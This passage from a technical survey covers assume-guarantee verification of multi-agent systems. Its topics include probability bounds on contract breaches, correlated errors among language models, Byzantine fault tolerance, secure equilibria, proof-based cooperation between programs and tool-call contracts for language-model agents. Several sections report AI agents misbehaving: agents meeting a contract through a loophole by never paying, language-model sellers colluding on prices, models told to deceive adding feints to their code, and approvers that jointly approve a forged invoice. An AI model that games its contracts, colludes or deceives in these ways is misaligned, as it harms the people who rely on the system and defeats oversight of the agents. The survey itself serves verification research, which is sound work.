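Training and verification took about 37 minutes for a platoon of three vehicles and two hours for six. The process timed out for 30 and 300 vehicles, so Zhou and colleagues reused the three-vehicle certificate. They justify this with a theorem that requires matching each vehicle in the new platoon to a different vehicle in the verified one. Neither 30 nor 300 vehicles can be matched to three in this way, so the theorem as stated does not cover the larger platoons.

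A certificate for a small group can fail for a larger one. Suppose the agents are arranged in a line, each agent's own coefficient is −1.5, and each adjacent neighbour contributes +1. With three agents, these conditions force every V towards 0, but with four they do not.

The proofs for three and six vehicles also assume that every vehicle runs the trained controller and shares its state with the others. Zhou and colleagues leave delays and outside disturbances to later work. They verify a learned model of the vehicles' motion and allow for its error, but they measure that error only at grid points, so it could be larger between them.

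Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, prove general rules for combining such certificates. In the simplest case, each component has a set of safe states, and the prover shows two things about it:

- from a safe state, any input that satisfies the component's assumption leads to another safe state;
- in a safe state, the component's output satisfies its guarantee.

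The prover then runs Misra and Chandy's two checks on the contracts. The components can be connected in loops because they are Moore machines, which have the delay that a circular proof requires.

Capucci and Myers extend the rules to systems that change continuously, using Lyapunov functions for components that stay near their goal while their inputs stay within limits. They also prove that if every step of one system corresponds to a step of a certified system, the first system is safe too. The drones' decision trees fail this condition whenever they choose a different action from the network. These theorems hold for any components that meet their conditions, but Capucci and Myers do not apply them to trained networks and leave practical tools to future work.

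### Comparing the three approaches

| Approach | Largest example | Proved or tested? | Assumption about other agents | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the network | Image network with 110 layers; two agents with 32 hidden units each | Proved for the image network; estimated for the agents | Partners behave as in training | The verifier runs out of memory or answers "unknown" |
| Verify a copy | Seven drones | Probabilities calculated for the trees; networks tested | Neighbours behave as in the recorded episodes | The copy and the network choose different actions |
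| Train a certificate | 1,024 agents tested; six vehicles proved | Qin and colleagues: tested. Zhou and colleagues: proved for a learned model | All agents use policies trained with the certificate | A condition fails between samples, or the proof runs out of time |

A developer can combine these checks with a shield. If a verifier proves that the network chooses only permitted actions in most regions of the state space but returns "unknown" for the rest, the shield needs to act only in those unresolved regions. After retraining the network, the developer has to repeat the verification or extend the shield to every region until the new proof is ready.

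## Adding up small probabilities of failure

Tests of trained agents usually produce a failure rate. For example, Farooq and Iqbal's simulated drones collided in 0.2% of episodes. An agent that sometimes fails does not satisfy {A} M {G}, which allows no exceptions. But if every agent rarely breaks its contract, the whole system should rarely be unsafe, and a short calculation shows how often.

### From one step to a whole run

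Suppose a sound rule shows that n agents keep the system safe as long as none commits a breach. Suppose also that the system runs for T steps, and that in each step, each agent commits a breach with probability at most e, given that no agent has committed one before.

1. If the system becomes unsafe, at least one agent has committed a breach, so there was a first step at which this happened.
2. For agent i to be among the first to fail, at step t, all agents must keep their contracts until then, which has probability at most 1. Agent i must then commit a breach, which has probability at most e. The probability of both together is at most e.
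3. There are nT pairs of an agent and a step. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Mathematicians call this the union bound.

Therefore

probability of any breach in T steps ≤ nTe.

With 100 agents, 10,000 steps and e = 10⁻⁸, this is 1%.

Steps 1 and 2 add probabilities to the first-violation argument, so the agents may rely on each other in a loop. Once one agent has failed, the others' assumptions may be false and they may fail far more often, but this doesn't affect the bound because the run already counts as a failure. The bound can therefore be too pessimistic. For example, if the planner writes an order for €50,000 and corrects it before the payer reads it, the run still counts as a failure.

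The risk grows with time. If each step takes one second, 10,000 steps last less than three hours, and the bound reaches 100% in under twelve days. To keep the risk below 1% for a year, the same 100 agents would need an e of about 3 × 10⁻¹².

### Correlated failures

The union bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose two agents each commit a breach with probability 1%. The probability of at least one breach is 2% if they never fail together, 1.99% if they fail independently, and 1% if they always fail together. The sum of the individual probabilities is therefore the worst case. A hundred copies of one network that all make the same mistake on the same input are less likely to cause at least one breach than a hundred unrelated networks with the same failure rate.

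But when the copies fail, all hundred fail at once. This matters if the system has a backup. Suppose a payment above €10,000 wrongly goes through only if two approvers both make a mistake, and each makes a mistake on one such payment in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, one payment in a million wrongly goes through. If both approvers run the same network and see the same input, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The individual error rates guarantee only that it is no higher than that. Any design that tolerates several faulty agents therefore needs evidence about how often they fail together, which nTe does not provide.

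### What testing can support

If an agent's true breach rate is p, the probability of seeing no breach in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 5% when pN = 3. A tester who sees no breach can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/N. To support a rate of 10⁻⁸, the tester needs about 300 million trials without a breach, which would take nine and a half years at one trial per second. A thousand simulators could run them in three and a half days, but the result would support that rate only if the simulators reproduce the events that cause one breach in a hundred million trials.

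If the 100 agents are all different, each needs its own trials. The tester must also allow for the chance that some of the 100 estimates are wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the tester can require 99.95% confidence in each, which raises the number of trials to about 760 million per agent.

Testing the whole system takes far less work. If 300 independent runs of 10,000 steps each, or three million joint steps in total, all stay safe, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the risk per run is at most 1%. However, this result covers only that combination of agents, so the company has to repeat the test whenever it replaces one. Testing agents separately makes sense if the results carry over to new partners.

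Whether they do depends on where the trials come from. The derivation of nTe requires only an average rate over the situations these agents create for each other while they all keep their contracts. Suppose a tester runs the payer with a planner that mostly writes orders below €2,000. A new planner then writes most of its orders just below €10,000, and the payer misreads one in 1,000 of those. The new planner keeps its promise H, and the earlier tests were sound, but the payer's breach rate is now much higher than those tests showed.

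A rate that holds after *every* breach-free history would still hold after the change of planner. Random trials cannot establish such a rate, because they may never include the worst history. A proof about the network or a shield can establish it. In that case, e covers only what the proof leaves out, such as a faulty sensor.

### Writing probabilities into the contract

The nTe bound treats every breach as a disaster. In 2010, Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues published rules that can give a better bound because they also account for what the other components do after a promise fails. Their models are probabilistic automata, which may have several options in each state, each with its own probabilities for what happens next. The options represent choices the model leaves open, such as which component moves first. A strategy is a rule for making these choices, and a promise must hold under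 every strategy.

The triple now contains two probabilities:

{A with probability ≥ a} M {G with probability ≥ g}

It means that under every strategy for which A has probability at least a, G has probability at least g. Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, illustrate it with a controller that shuts down a device. The controller first tries to send a warning, which succeeds with probability 0.8. If the device has received no warning, it fails during shutdown with probability 0.1. Let A be "a warning comes before any shutdown" and G be "the device never fails". Then:

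{true} controller {A with probability ≥ 0.8}
{A with probability ≥ 0.8} device {G with probability ≥ 0.98}

By the ordered rule, the two together avoid failure with probability at least 0.98, because the risk is at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%. Counting every missing warning as a failure would have given 20%. To check the second triple, a program searches for a strategy that keeps the probability of A at 0.8 or above but pushes the probability of G below 0.98. This is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently.

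To find A, Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker adapted the learning method of Cobleigh and colleagues. The algorithm L* generates an assumption without a probability, and a model checker calculates the lowest probability at which the assumption would be enough for the proof. In the example, the first assumption was that no shutdown ever happens. This would have been enough if it held with probability at least 0.8, but the controller always shuts the device down eventually. The second assumption was A, and the proof succeeded. When the target was 0.99 instead of 0.98, the program found the real violation.

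The table shows four of their cases, with the size of the component that each learned assumption replaces.

| System | States in the component | States in the assumption | Time | Proved probability | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of 3 sensors | 10,662 | 2 | 5 s | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Consensus, 2 processes | 113,569 | 10 | 108 s | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Consensus, 3 processes | 38,193 | 14 | 864 s | 97.5% | no result in 24 hours |
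| Client–server, 8 clients | 81 | 9 | 1,366 s | 90% | 90% |

The proved figure matched the exact one wherever the direct check finished, but this is not guaranteed. There may be no suitable assumption even if the conclusion is true, unlike in the ordered rule without probabilities. This is because a condition and a single number cannot describe everything that matters about a random component. When the program runs out of proposals, it reports a lower and an upper bound on the probability of safety. Using a probabilistic automaton as the assumption avoids the problem, though in the worst case it has to describe the whole component.

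### Mutual promises about probabilities

The usual circular argument starts from the first step that violates a guarantee, but no single step violates a guarantee about the probability of a whole run. One bad run is enough to refute "no order ever exceeds €10,000", whereas refuting "this holds with probability at least 99%" takes a set of bad runs whose total probability is above 1%.

Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, extend a circular rule by Kwiatkowska and colleagues that deals with this by giving the circle a starting point. It has three premises, and each promise in them comes with a required probability:

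1. If A₁ holds, component M₁ ensures A₂.
2. If A₂ holds, component M₂ ensures G.
3. M₂ ensures A₁ without any assumption.

M₁ relies on M₂ for A₁, and M₂ relies on M₁ for A₂. But under the third premise, A₁ holds whatever M₁ does, so the prover can establish A₁, then A₂, then G. This is like the payer that refuses every large order. The rule doesn't cover two components whose promises all depend on each other, but the nTe bound does, because its contracts apply to single traces and the prover uses probability only when counting breaches.

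Mertens and colleagues also allow for probabilities that nobody knows exactly. The simpler case is an unknown constant, such as the rate p at which a network loses messages. Both the ordered and the circular rule still work, and the conclusion holds for every value of p that satisfies all the premises. The premises can exclude some safe values. In one of their examples, the ordered rule proves that the system meets its requirement for p up to 0.1, but the system meets it for every p up to 1/9.

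It is more dangerous to assume that an unknown probability stays the same in a given state. One of their counterexamples amounts to the following. Each time a component reaches a certain state, it goes left with an unknown probability q between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise goes right. Harm occurs if it goes left the first time and right the second. If q is the same both times, the risk is q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. But if a second component changes its own state between the two choices, the joint model is in a different state each time, so q may differ. If q is 0.9 the first time and 0.1 the second, the risk is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 81%. A proof that used the 25% bound would be wrong, even though each component passed its check and the proof was ordered.

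Mertens and colleagues prove that the rules are sound if the probability can take any value in its range at each step, depending on everything that has happened so far. This is also the more realistic assumption for learned agents, whose error rates may change with what other agents do. Mertens and colleagues have not yet implemented the rules.

### Training agents to keep such promises

In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023) train each agent separately against an opponent that stands in for its neighbours and may do anything their specifications allow. The agent learns the policy with the highest probability of success in the worst case. While running, it needs to know only how its neighbours are doing on their own tasks. For example, a traffic light needs to know only whether fewer than 10, 10 to 20, or more than 20 cars are waiting at the next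 junction.

Kazemi and colleagues prove that the probability of two agents both succeeding is at least the product of their worst-case success probabilities. If each is 0.9, this guarantees 0.81, slightly better than the 0.8 guaranteed by adding the failure probabilities. But the proof assumes that once the current states and actions are fixed, chance affects each agent independently. A storm that slows traffic at every junction would violate this assumption. Adding the failure probabilities doesn't require it, and gives nearly as good a guarantee when failures are rare. For nine agents with worst-case success probabilities of 0.99, the product guarantees 0.914 and adding the failure probabilities guarantees 0.91.

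The result also needs a deadline. Kazemi and colleagues state a version without one, but the two registers that copy each other are a counterexample. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of writing a 1 by mistake in its first step. If d ever equals 1, c certainly will too, and vice versa, so both worst-case values are 100%, as is their product. But a 1 appears only if one of the agents makes the mistake, so the true probability that both registers ever equal 1 is about 2%. With a deadline, the worst case includes runs in which d first equals 1 at the last moment, too late for c to copy it, and the bound is correct.

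Kazemi and colleagues' experiments included 16 heated rooms in a circle and nine road junctions. Each room had to stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps, and no junction could have more than 20 cars waiting at any point in 100 steps. Because the rooms were alike, they trained on three and used the policy for all 16. Training took 10 minutes for the rooms and 100 minutes for the junctions. They estimated success rates from 1,000 simulations at each stage of training, so even a perfect score would show only that the failure rate was at most about 0.3% per run. The values the agents learned are not certified either, because the convergence theorem they cite covers value tables and unlimited training, and the agents for the rooms and junctions were trained with deep learning.

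If the model is known exactly, a program can calculate the policies instead. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024) does this for two agents that share a limit on the probability of failure. A limit of 5%, for example, might give one agent 2% and the other 3%. Each agent assumes that the other stays within its share, so by the union bound they stay within the limit together. The policies earned close to the best possible reward, and the problem size and computing time were both about a tenth of those for a joint calculation.

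Each agent makes an assumption about the other, but neither needs it to stay safe, because in this model one agent's actions never affect the other's movements. The assumption affects only the reward they share, by letting each agent plan for the worst case without considering partners that would break their own rules. Each specification also covers only one agent's run, so it cannot require that the agents never collide. Someone would first have to divide that requirement into separate rules, such as when each agent may enter the crossing. Lamport raised the same difficulty about mutual exclusion.

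Klukas and Neary use probabilistic contracts for teams whose members have different abilities. Each subtask has a deadline and a required probability of success, which must hold from every state in which the earlier subtasks may leave the team. Because of this condition, the probabilities multiply even if failures are correlated. For example, if six subtasks in a row each have at least a 99% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is at least 94%.

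Their algorithm chooses the required probabilities and assigns the subtasks to agents. It then trains the policies that fall furthest short of them, measures the policies again and revises the plan. In one example, a chess king, knight and rook move through a maze and press plates to open gates so the king can reach a throne. After about 940,000 training steps, the king pressed its first plate in only 1% of trials and reached the throne in 55%. The algorithm switched to another route and reassigned some plates. After 2.75 million steps, the six subtasks in the plan had measured success rates of 98% to 100%.

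On three other benchmarks, every final test succeeded. Each benchmark had five training runs with 50 final tests per run, so the results show only that any one trained team has a failure rate of at most about 6%. The algorithm measures each subtask on 128 episodes. If all of them succeed, the subtask's failure rate is at most about 2.3%, and the bounds for six subtasks add up to 14%. Klukas and Neary acknowledge that their estimates are not certified, since the tests sample starting states while the contract covers the worst one. The competing methods took roughly 7 to 11 times as long to train, but they also used a different learning algorithm, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the contracts.

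Under these contracts, harm counts as a failure only if it stops the team from finishing its tasks correctly and on time. A payer could therefore satisfy its contract by paying every order within the deadline and then paying one of them again. The team also works on one subtask at a time, and the theory assumes that idle agents do not interfere. The agents therefore rely on each other in sequence, and the guarantee doesn't extend to agents that all act at once.

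## Relying on agents that may not comply

A low breach rate makes failures rare, but after one breach the circular rule no longer guarantees anything about the remaining agents. Past tests are also weak evidence that an agent will comply if another company runs it and would gain from a breach. Anyone who relies on such agents needs either a system that survives some breaches or a reason to expect compliance, such as that no agent gains from a breach or that each agent complies as long as the others do.

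### Tolerating a limited number of breaches

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked how many faulty agents a group can tolerate if a faulty agent may do anything, including telling different agents different things. One agent sends an order to all the others, and two conditions must hold:

- all compliant receivers act on the same order;
- if the sender complies, they act on the order it sent.

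If every agent reports its opinion in this way, all compliant agents get the same list of opinions, so they reach the same decision by majority vote.

Three agents can't achieve this if one of them may be faulty. Suppose a coordinator tells two payers either to pay or to hold. Payer 1 is told to pay, but payer 2 reports being told to hold. Payer 1 can't tell whether payer 2 is misreporting or the coordinator sent two different orders. Payer 1 must obey the coordinator if the coordinator complies, so it has to pay whenever it is told to, whatever payer 2 reports. For the same reason, payer 2 has to hold whenever it is told to hold. A faulty coordinator can therefore make one compliant payer pay and the other hold.

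In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f faulty ones. If a group of 3f or fewer could do it, three agents could each simulate about a third of that group. If one of the three were faulty, it would control at most f of the simulated agents, which the group can tolerate. The three agents could therefore tolerate one faulty agent, which is impossible with only three. Settling for approximate agreement, such as acting within ten minutes of each other, does not lower the bound.

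Lamport and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves it. A group of ten agents can tolerate three faulty members, since 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. The sender gives its order to the nine others. Each of them relays the order it received to the other eight, each of those eight relays that to the remaining seven, and each of those seven to the remaining six. At every level, the receivers take the majority of the reports.

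- If the sender complies, at least six of the nine receivers report its order correctly and outvote the other three.
- If the sender is faulty, at most two of the receivers are. The repeated exchanges then give all compliant receivers the same nine reports, so they reach the same result.

A single order takes 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 = 3,609 messages. If a fourth agent fails, the guarantee no longer holds for any of the others.

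The algorithm requires that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that agents notice when a message is missing. If agents can also sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, the two conditions can be met with any number of faulty agents. Payer 2 could then no longer misreport the coordinator's order, and two contradictory signed orders would expose the coordinator. But signatures do not protect the vote itself, because six faulty agents out of ten can still outvote the other four.

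Each agent here assumes that at most f of the others breach, which is a weaker assumption than the circular rule's, that none do. But the guarantee covers only what the compliant agents do. If each of the ten agents could send money by itself, one faulty agent could overpay, so the account has to require several approvals. If at most three agents are faulty, four approvals ensure that at least one compliant agent agreed, but requiring more than seven would let the faulty agents block every payment. Voting doesn't help when a single breach does the harm directly, as when a car brakes harder than assumed.

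### When the agents are copies of one model

Whether a group stays within the bound depends on how often its agents fail together. If each of ten approvers breaches its contract on 1% of payments, independently of the others, four or more fail together on about two payments in a million. If the approvers are copies of one model, all ten may fail on the same 1% of payments, which would make failures of four or more about 5,000 times as frequent.

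Three different models aren't enough either. With ten agents, one model must supply at least four, so a flaw in that model affects more agents than the bound allows. The proof is the same as the one above, with each model replacing an agent that simulates a third of the group. To survive the failure of any one model, the group needs at least four models, each supplying at most three agents.

Even then, different models may fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models from one leaderboard to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. For 349 models from another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company,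 and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Using more accurate models as approvers may therefore reduce failures but make the remaining ones more likely to be shared.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting gives no way to identify which one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found, in a small exploratory sample, that GPT-4.1 and Claude models made some of the same errors with high confidence.

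These results measure errors on exam questions, and contract breaches with other causes, such as a crashed server, may be much less correlated. The results do apply to approvers that judge the same documents, particularly if an attacker can choose the documents. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that a designer could use before choosing f. Among cases where at least one of two models is wrong, the measure compares how often both give the same wrong answer with the frequency expected from their separate error rates.

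### Meeting a contract by making others fail

If nobody can limit the number of breaches, the designer can try to make compliance each agent's best choice. A badly written contract undermines this by letting an agent meet it without delivering what it guarantees. Suppose the payer guarantees to pay every order eventually, assuming that the planner writes a new order every month and never replaces an unpaid one. A payer that never pays meets this contract, because after the first order the planner must either skip a month or replace the unpaid order, and both make the assumption false.

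The stricter reading of contracts does not prevent this, because "eventually" sets no deadline. If the payer had to pay within a week, failing to do so would breach the contract while the assumption still held.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes the same loophole in a system that answers requests. In synthesis, a program constructs an agent from its specification, and that agent may well use the loophole. An agent rewarded during training for meeting its contract might use it too.

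Chatterjee and Henzinger (2007), in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis*, looked for a way to construct two agents at once without this result. Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the agents' specifications. They compared three requirements:

- **Cooperation.** The two agents meet Φ₁ and Φ₂ when they run together.
- **Competition.** Each agent meets its own specification whatever the other does.
- **Assume-guarantee.** Whatever agent 2 does, Φ₁ holds if Φ₂ does. Whatever agent 1 does, Φ₂ holds if Φ₁ does. And when the two constructed agents run together, both specifications hold.

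Without the last condition, two agents that always made each other fail would qualify.

The test case amounts to two agents that share an account. Only one may use it at a time, and an agent that asks for it must eventually get it. To ask, an agent raises a flag, gives the other agent priority, and waits while a condition holds. The synthesis program must choose this condition from eight candidates.

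If the agents are assumed to cooperate, one solution is for them to use the account strictly in turn. But if one stops asking for it, the other will soon be stuck waiting forever. No solution exists if the agents are assumed to compete, because either agent can always ignore the other and start using the account while the other is using it.

The assume-guarantee requirement leaves exactly one solution, a well-known algorithm by Gary Peterson. Each agent waits only while the other's flag is up and the other has priority. If both ask, the one that gave away priority last has to wait. Agent 2 can keep agent 1 waiting only by asking for the account, having priority and not taking it, but then its own request goes unanswered. It can also break in while agent 1 is using the account, but the ban on simultaneous use is part of both specifications. Either way, it can't make agent 1 fail without failing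 itself. (Anyone who implements this should follow the paper's text. The printed program swaps the two values of the priority variable, which would let both agents in at once.)

### Secure equilibria

The solution is a secure equilibrium, which means that neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Doing better is judged by two aims, in order: meeting the agent's own specification, then making the other agent fail. When both specifications hold in such an equilibrium, an agent can make the other fail only by also failing its own specification. The second aim is included so that the result covers every agent that puts its own specification first, even one that wants to harm the other.

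Sometimes no such equilibrium exists. For example, a payer that has already collected its fee may be able to make the planner fail and still meet its own specification whatever happens, in which case nothing deters it. Chatterjee and Henzinger's algorithm finds the states where an agent can do this and keeps the constructed agents away from them when it can.

An equilibrium may also rest on threats. Suppose two agents take turns using an account, and each needs to keep making payments. Either can freeze the account permanently. If each pays at every turn and freezes the account as soon as the other fails to pay, they are in a secure equilibrium. But if one agent misses a single turn because of a network fault, the other freezes the account and neither can pay again.

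Nayak and Schmuck (2024), in *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games*, replace such threats with contracts. Let ψ₁ be the promise that agent 1 never freezes the account, ψ₂ the same promise by agent 2, and Φ₁ agent 1's goal of paying again and again. Agent 1's contract is then

ψ₁ and (if ψ₂ then Φ₁).

The agent must keep its own promise unconditionally, but it must achieve its goal only if the other agent also keeps its promise. Under this rule, a missed turn does no lasting harm.

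Each agent can meet its contract whatever the other does. Any two agents that meet their contracts form a secure equilibrium, so each agent's maker can choose its own implementation. The contracts also allow every run in which both agents reach their goals. Nayak and Schmuck give an algorithm for any number of agents, but it takes exponential time and sometimes fails to find contracts that exist.

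Others have tried to close the loophole by changing the assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) computes assumptions that are strong enough for the agent to meet its guarantee and that the others can meet whatever the agent does. The assumption of monthly orders fails the second condition, because the planner can't keep its promises if the payer never pays. The planner could instead promise to write a new order within a month of each payment. The payer could then no longer make the assumption false by never paying, so it would have to pay.

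*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) keeps the assumption about the other agents but requires that the agent never prevent them from meeting it. If the others meet the assumption whenever they can, both the assumption and the guarantee hold.

All these results show only that an agent with the aims the designer wrote down doesn't benefit from a breach. They don't cover breaches caused by a broken sensor or by a maker that profits when the whole system fails. Secure equilibria also consider only one deviating agent at a time. Nayak and Schmuck mention a stricter notion, the doomsday equilibrium, in which any coalition that makes one agent fail makes every agent fail.

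It is therefore worth checking first what an agent can achieve without anyone's compliance. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2022) uses contracts to do this for an example with voters and someone who may punish them for their votes. With five voters, a check of the whole system covered 6.4 million states and timed out after two hours. Checking one voter against a simplified model of the rest covered 55,000 states and took at most eight seconds.

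### Complying on condition that the others do

An agent could also protect itself by complying if and only if the other agent does. If both agents do this, they could both comply or both not comply, as with the naive circular rule.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies this problem for two programs that can read each other's source code. Both programs do better if both comply than if neither does, but each gains by not complying, whatever the other does. The programs can't decide by simulating each other, because each simulation would contain another, without end. A program that complies only with exact copies of itself would not comply with a copy that had an extra comment in its code.

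Their program FairBot instead looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will comply with it, and complies only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never complies with a program that doesn't comply in return.

Two FairBots both comply rather than waiting for each other forever. Let A be the statement that the first complies and B the statement that the second does, and let □A mean that A has a proof.

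1. From the two programs, one can read off that □B → A and □A → B.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" also gives a proof of each: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Together, lines 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other complies, and so complies itself.

Löb's theorem applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system can prove "if X has a proof, then X", it can prove X. The proof uses a self-referential sentence S, "if S has a proof, then X." Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S gives a proof of X, and X follows by the premise. This argument derives X from the assumption that S has a proof, so it proves S. Since S has a proof, X follows.

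Whether two agents comply depends on what each does when it finds no proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider an agent that complies unless it finds a proof that the other will not. By the same argument, two such agents both find that proof, and neither complies. When the researchers asked about 100 computer science students and academics what two FairBots would do, about 95% expected the search for a proof to fail.

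### Limited time for proofs

FairBot as defined so far may search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits the search to proofs of at most k characters. If k is too small, two FairBots find no proof and do not comply. But the shortest proof that they comply grows only about as fast as the number of digits in k, so when k is large enough, the proof fits within the limit and both comply.

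Critch proves the same result for any two agents, even if their programs differ, that each comply if they find a proof that the other will, provided each searches far enough. The required search limit, k, may increase with the length of the other agent's code. Critch's theorem establishes that a large enough k exists but does not calculate it.

FairBot also complies with programs that always comply. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a missed opportunity and propose PrudentBot, which complies only if it can also prove that the other program would not comply with a program that never complies. PrudentBot complies with FairBot and with itself, but takes advantage of programs that comply unconditionally. This is a drawback for a safety argument, because shielded agents keep their promises unconditionally and PrudentBot would take advantage of them too.

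### The same argument with time instead of proofs

The one-step delay lets circular safety proofs avoid the two-outcome problem. These proofs match the FairBot derivation if □g means "g held at all earlier steps" instead of "g has a proof". Then g₂ ▷ g₁ is the same as □g₂ → g₁, the two premises of the circular rule are line 1 of the derivation, and the other lines follow as before. Löb's theorem becomes the principle of induction: if g holds at a step whenever it held at all earlier steps, then g holds at every step.

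In both cases, an agent's compliance depends on the other agent's earlier conduct or on a proof about its compliance, not directly on whether it is complying now. This removes the second outcome. Barasz and colleagues use a general theorem that such rules have only one solution if every mention of an agent's behaviour appears inside a statement that something can be proved.

The difference matters when agents must act at the same moment, like the two agents that can lift food only together. The delay does not help them, but two FairBots in their position would both lift the food without a central program assigning their actions. This requires each FairBot to be able to read the other's program.

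### Objections and replies

The most serious obstacle is the need for a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, which Barasz and colleagues themselves call artificial. A maker may refuse to show its code, or show code that its agent doesn't run, and a trained network's weights are of little use in a proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) therefore has agents express their policies as code. A maker could also publish only the shield around its network, which is enough to prove compliance. The other agents would still need evidence that the shield is installed and that the network can't bypass it.

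Searching for proofs may take too long. If an agent tries all texts in alphabetical order, the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order. If both agents try the known proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This works best if the agents follow a common standard, so that a proof for one pair also fits others. In 2022, Critch and colleagues still listed running such agents on an ordinary computer as an open problem, though they expected it to be possible.

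Real agents are rarely certain, so Critch and colleagues also consider agents that comply with probability q if they can prove that the other complies with probability at least q. The probability that both comply is then at least 2q − 1, which is 98% if q is 99%. But each agent still needs a proof about the other's probability of complying, and a language model that only reads code and forms an opinion doesn't have such a proof.

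*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how reliable such opinions are. Language models read 239 programs and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they scrambled all names. Newer models may do better. However, the task was easier than FairBot's, because the partner was fixed and nobody had written the programs to mislead a reader. In another experiment, models told to deceive added feints to their programs, but did not earn much more than their opponents.

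Agents that follow different rules are another difficulty. Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when FairBot meets an agent that gives others the benefit of the doubt. They conjecture that the other agent complies and FairBot does not.

With more than two agents, one refusal can make the whole group refuse. If each of ten agents requires a proof that all the others will comply, and one never complies, none of them will. A threshold prevents this. Suppose seven of the ten comply if they find a proof that at least seven will. A proof that these seven comply would be enough for each of them, so the five-line derivation shows that they do, whatever the other three do. When too few agents comply, refusing must be safe. A car at a crossing can usually wait, but a car on a motorway can't stop keeping a safe distance because a nearby car is driven recklessly.

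The derivation also works for harmful promises. Suppose each of two approvers will approve a forged invoice if it finds a proof that the other will approve it. If A and B now stand for their approvals, all five lines of the derivation remain valid, so both approve the invoice.

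## Contracts for agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model consists of the model, which writes text, and a program that carries out some of this text as tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, such as "transfer €8,000 to this account", which the program passes to a bank, a file system or another agent. No one can prove what the model will write next, but software can read each request before it takes effect. Recent proposals therefore define the agent's contract in terms of these requests.

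### What the contract can mention

The checking software can observe which tool the agent calls, with what values, in what order and how often, as well as which permissions the agent holds and who sent each message. "The payer never calls the transfer tool with an amount above €10,000" is as exact a guarantee for a language model as for an ordinary program.

Contracts about whether a message is true are harder to write. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent made choices, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A contract on the form and sender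 of messages would not have helped, because every lie was a well-formed message from a permitted sender.

An agent's reasons are even harder to check. Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Each agent only set a price, which it was allowed to do, and honest competitors may also end up charging the same price. A rule against collusion concerns why the agents chose their prices, but the record of tool calls does not contain their reasons.

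### Contracts over a record of tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that checks an agent's sequence of tool calls against contracts. The contracts combine simple tests, such as "the agent calls the refund tool" or "the amount is at most 42", with temporal logic operators, such as "always" and "until". The tests only compare recorded values and counters, so the check doesn't use a language model. A contract's assumption may refer only to what the agent's environment determines, including tool results, permissions and the actions of other agents.

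In their main example, an agent must obtain approval before it makes a refund, and no refund may exceed $42. Suppose the contract also assumes that the company's policy service supplies valid data. ContrAgent can then give three verdicts, where a condition has failed "for good" if no continuation of the run could repair it:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE | Neither the assumption nor the guarantee has failed for good | The agent has approval and proposes a refund of $30 |
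| FAIL | The guarantee has failed for good, but the assumption has not | The agent has approval and proposes a refund of $50 |
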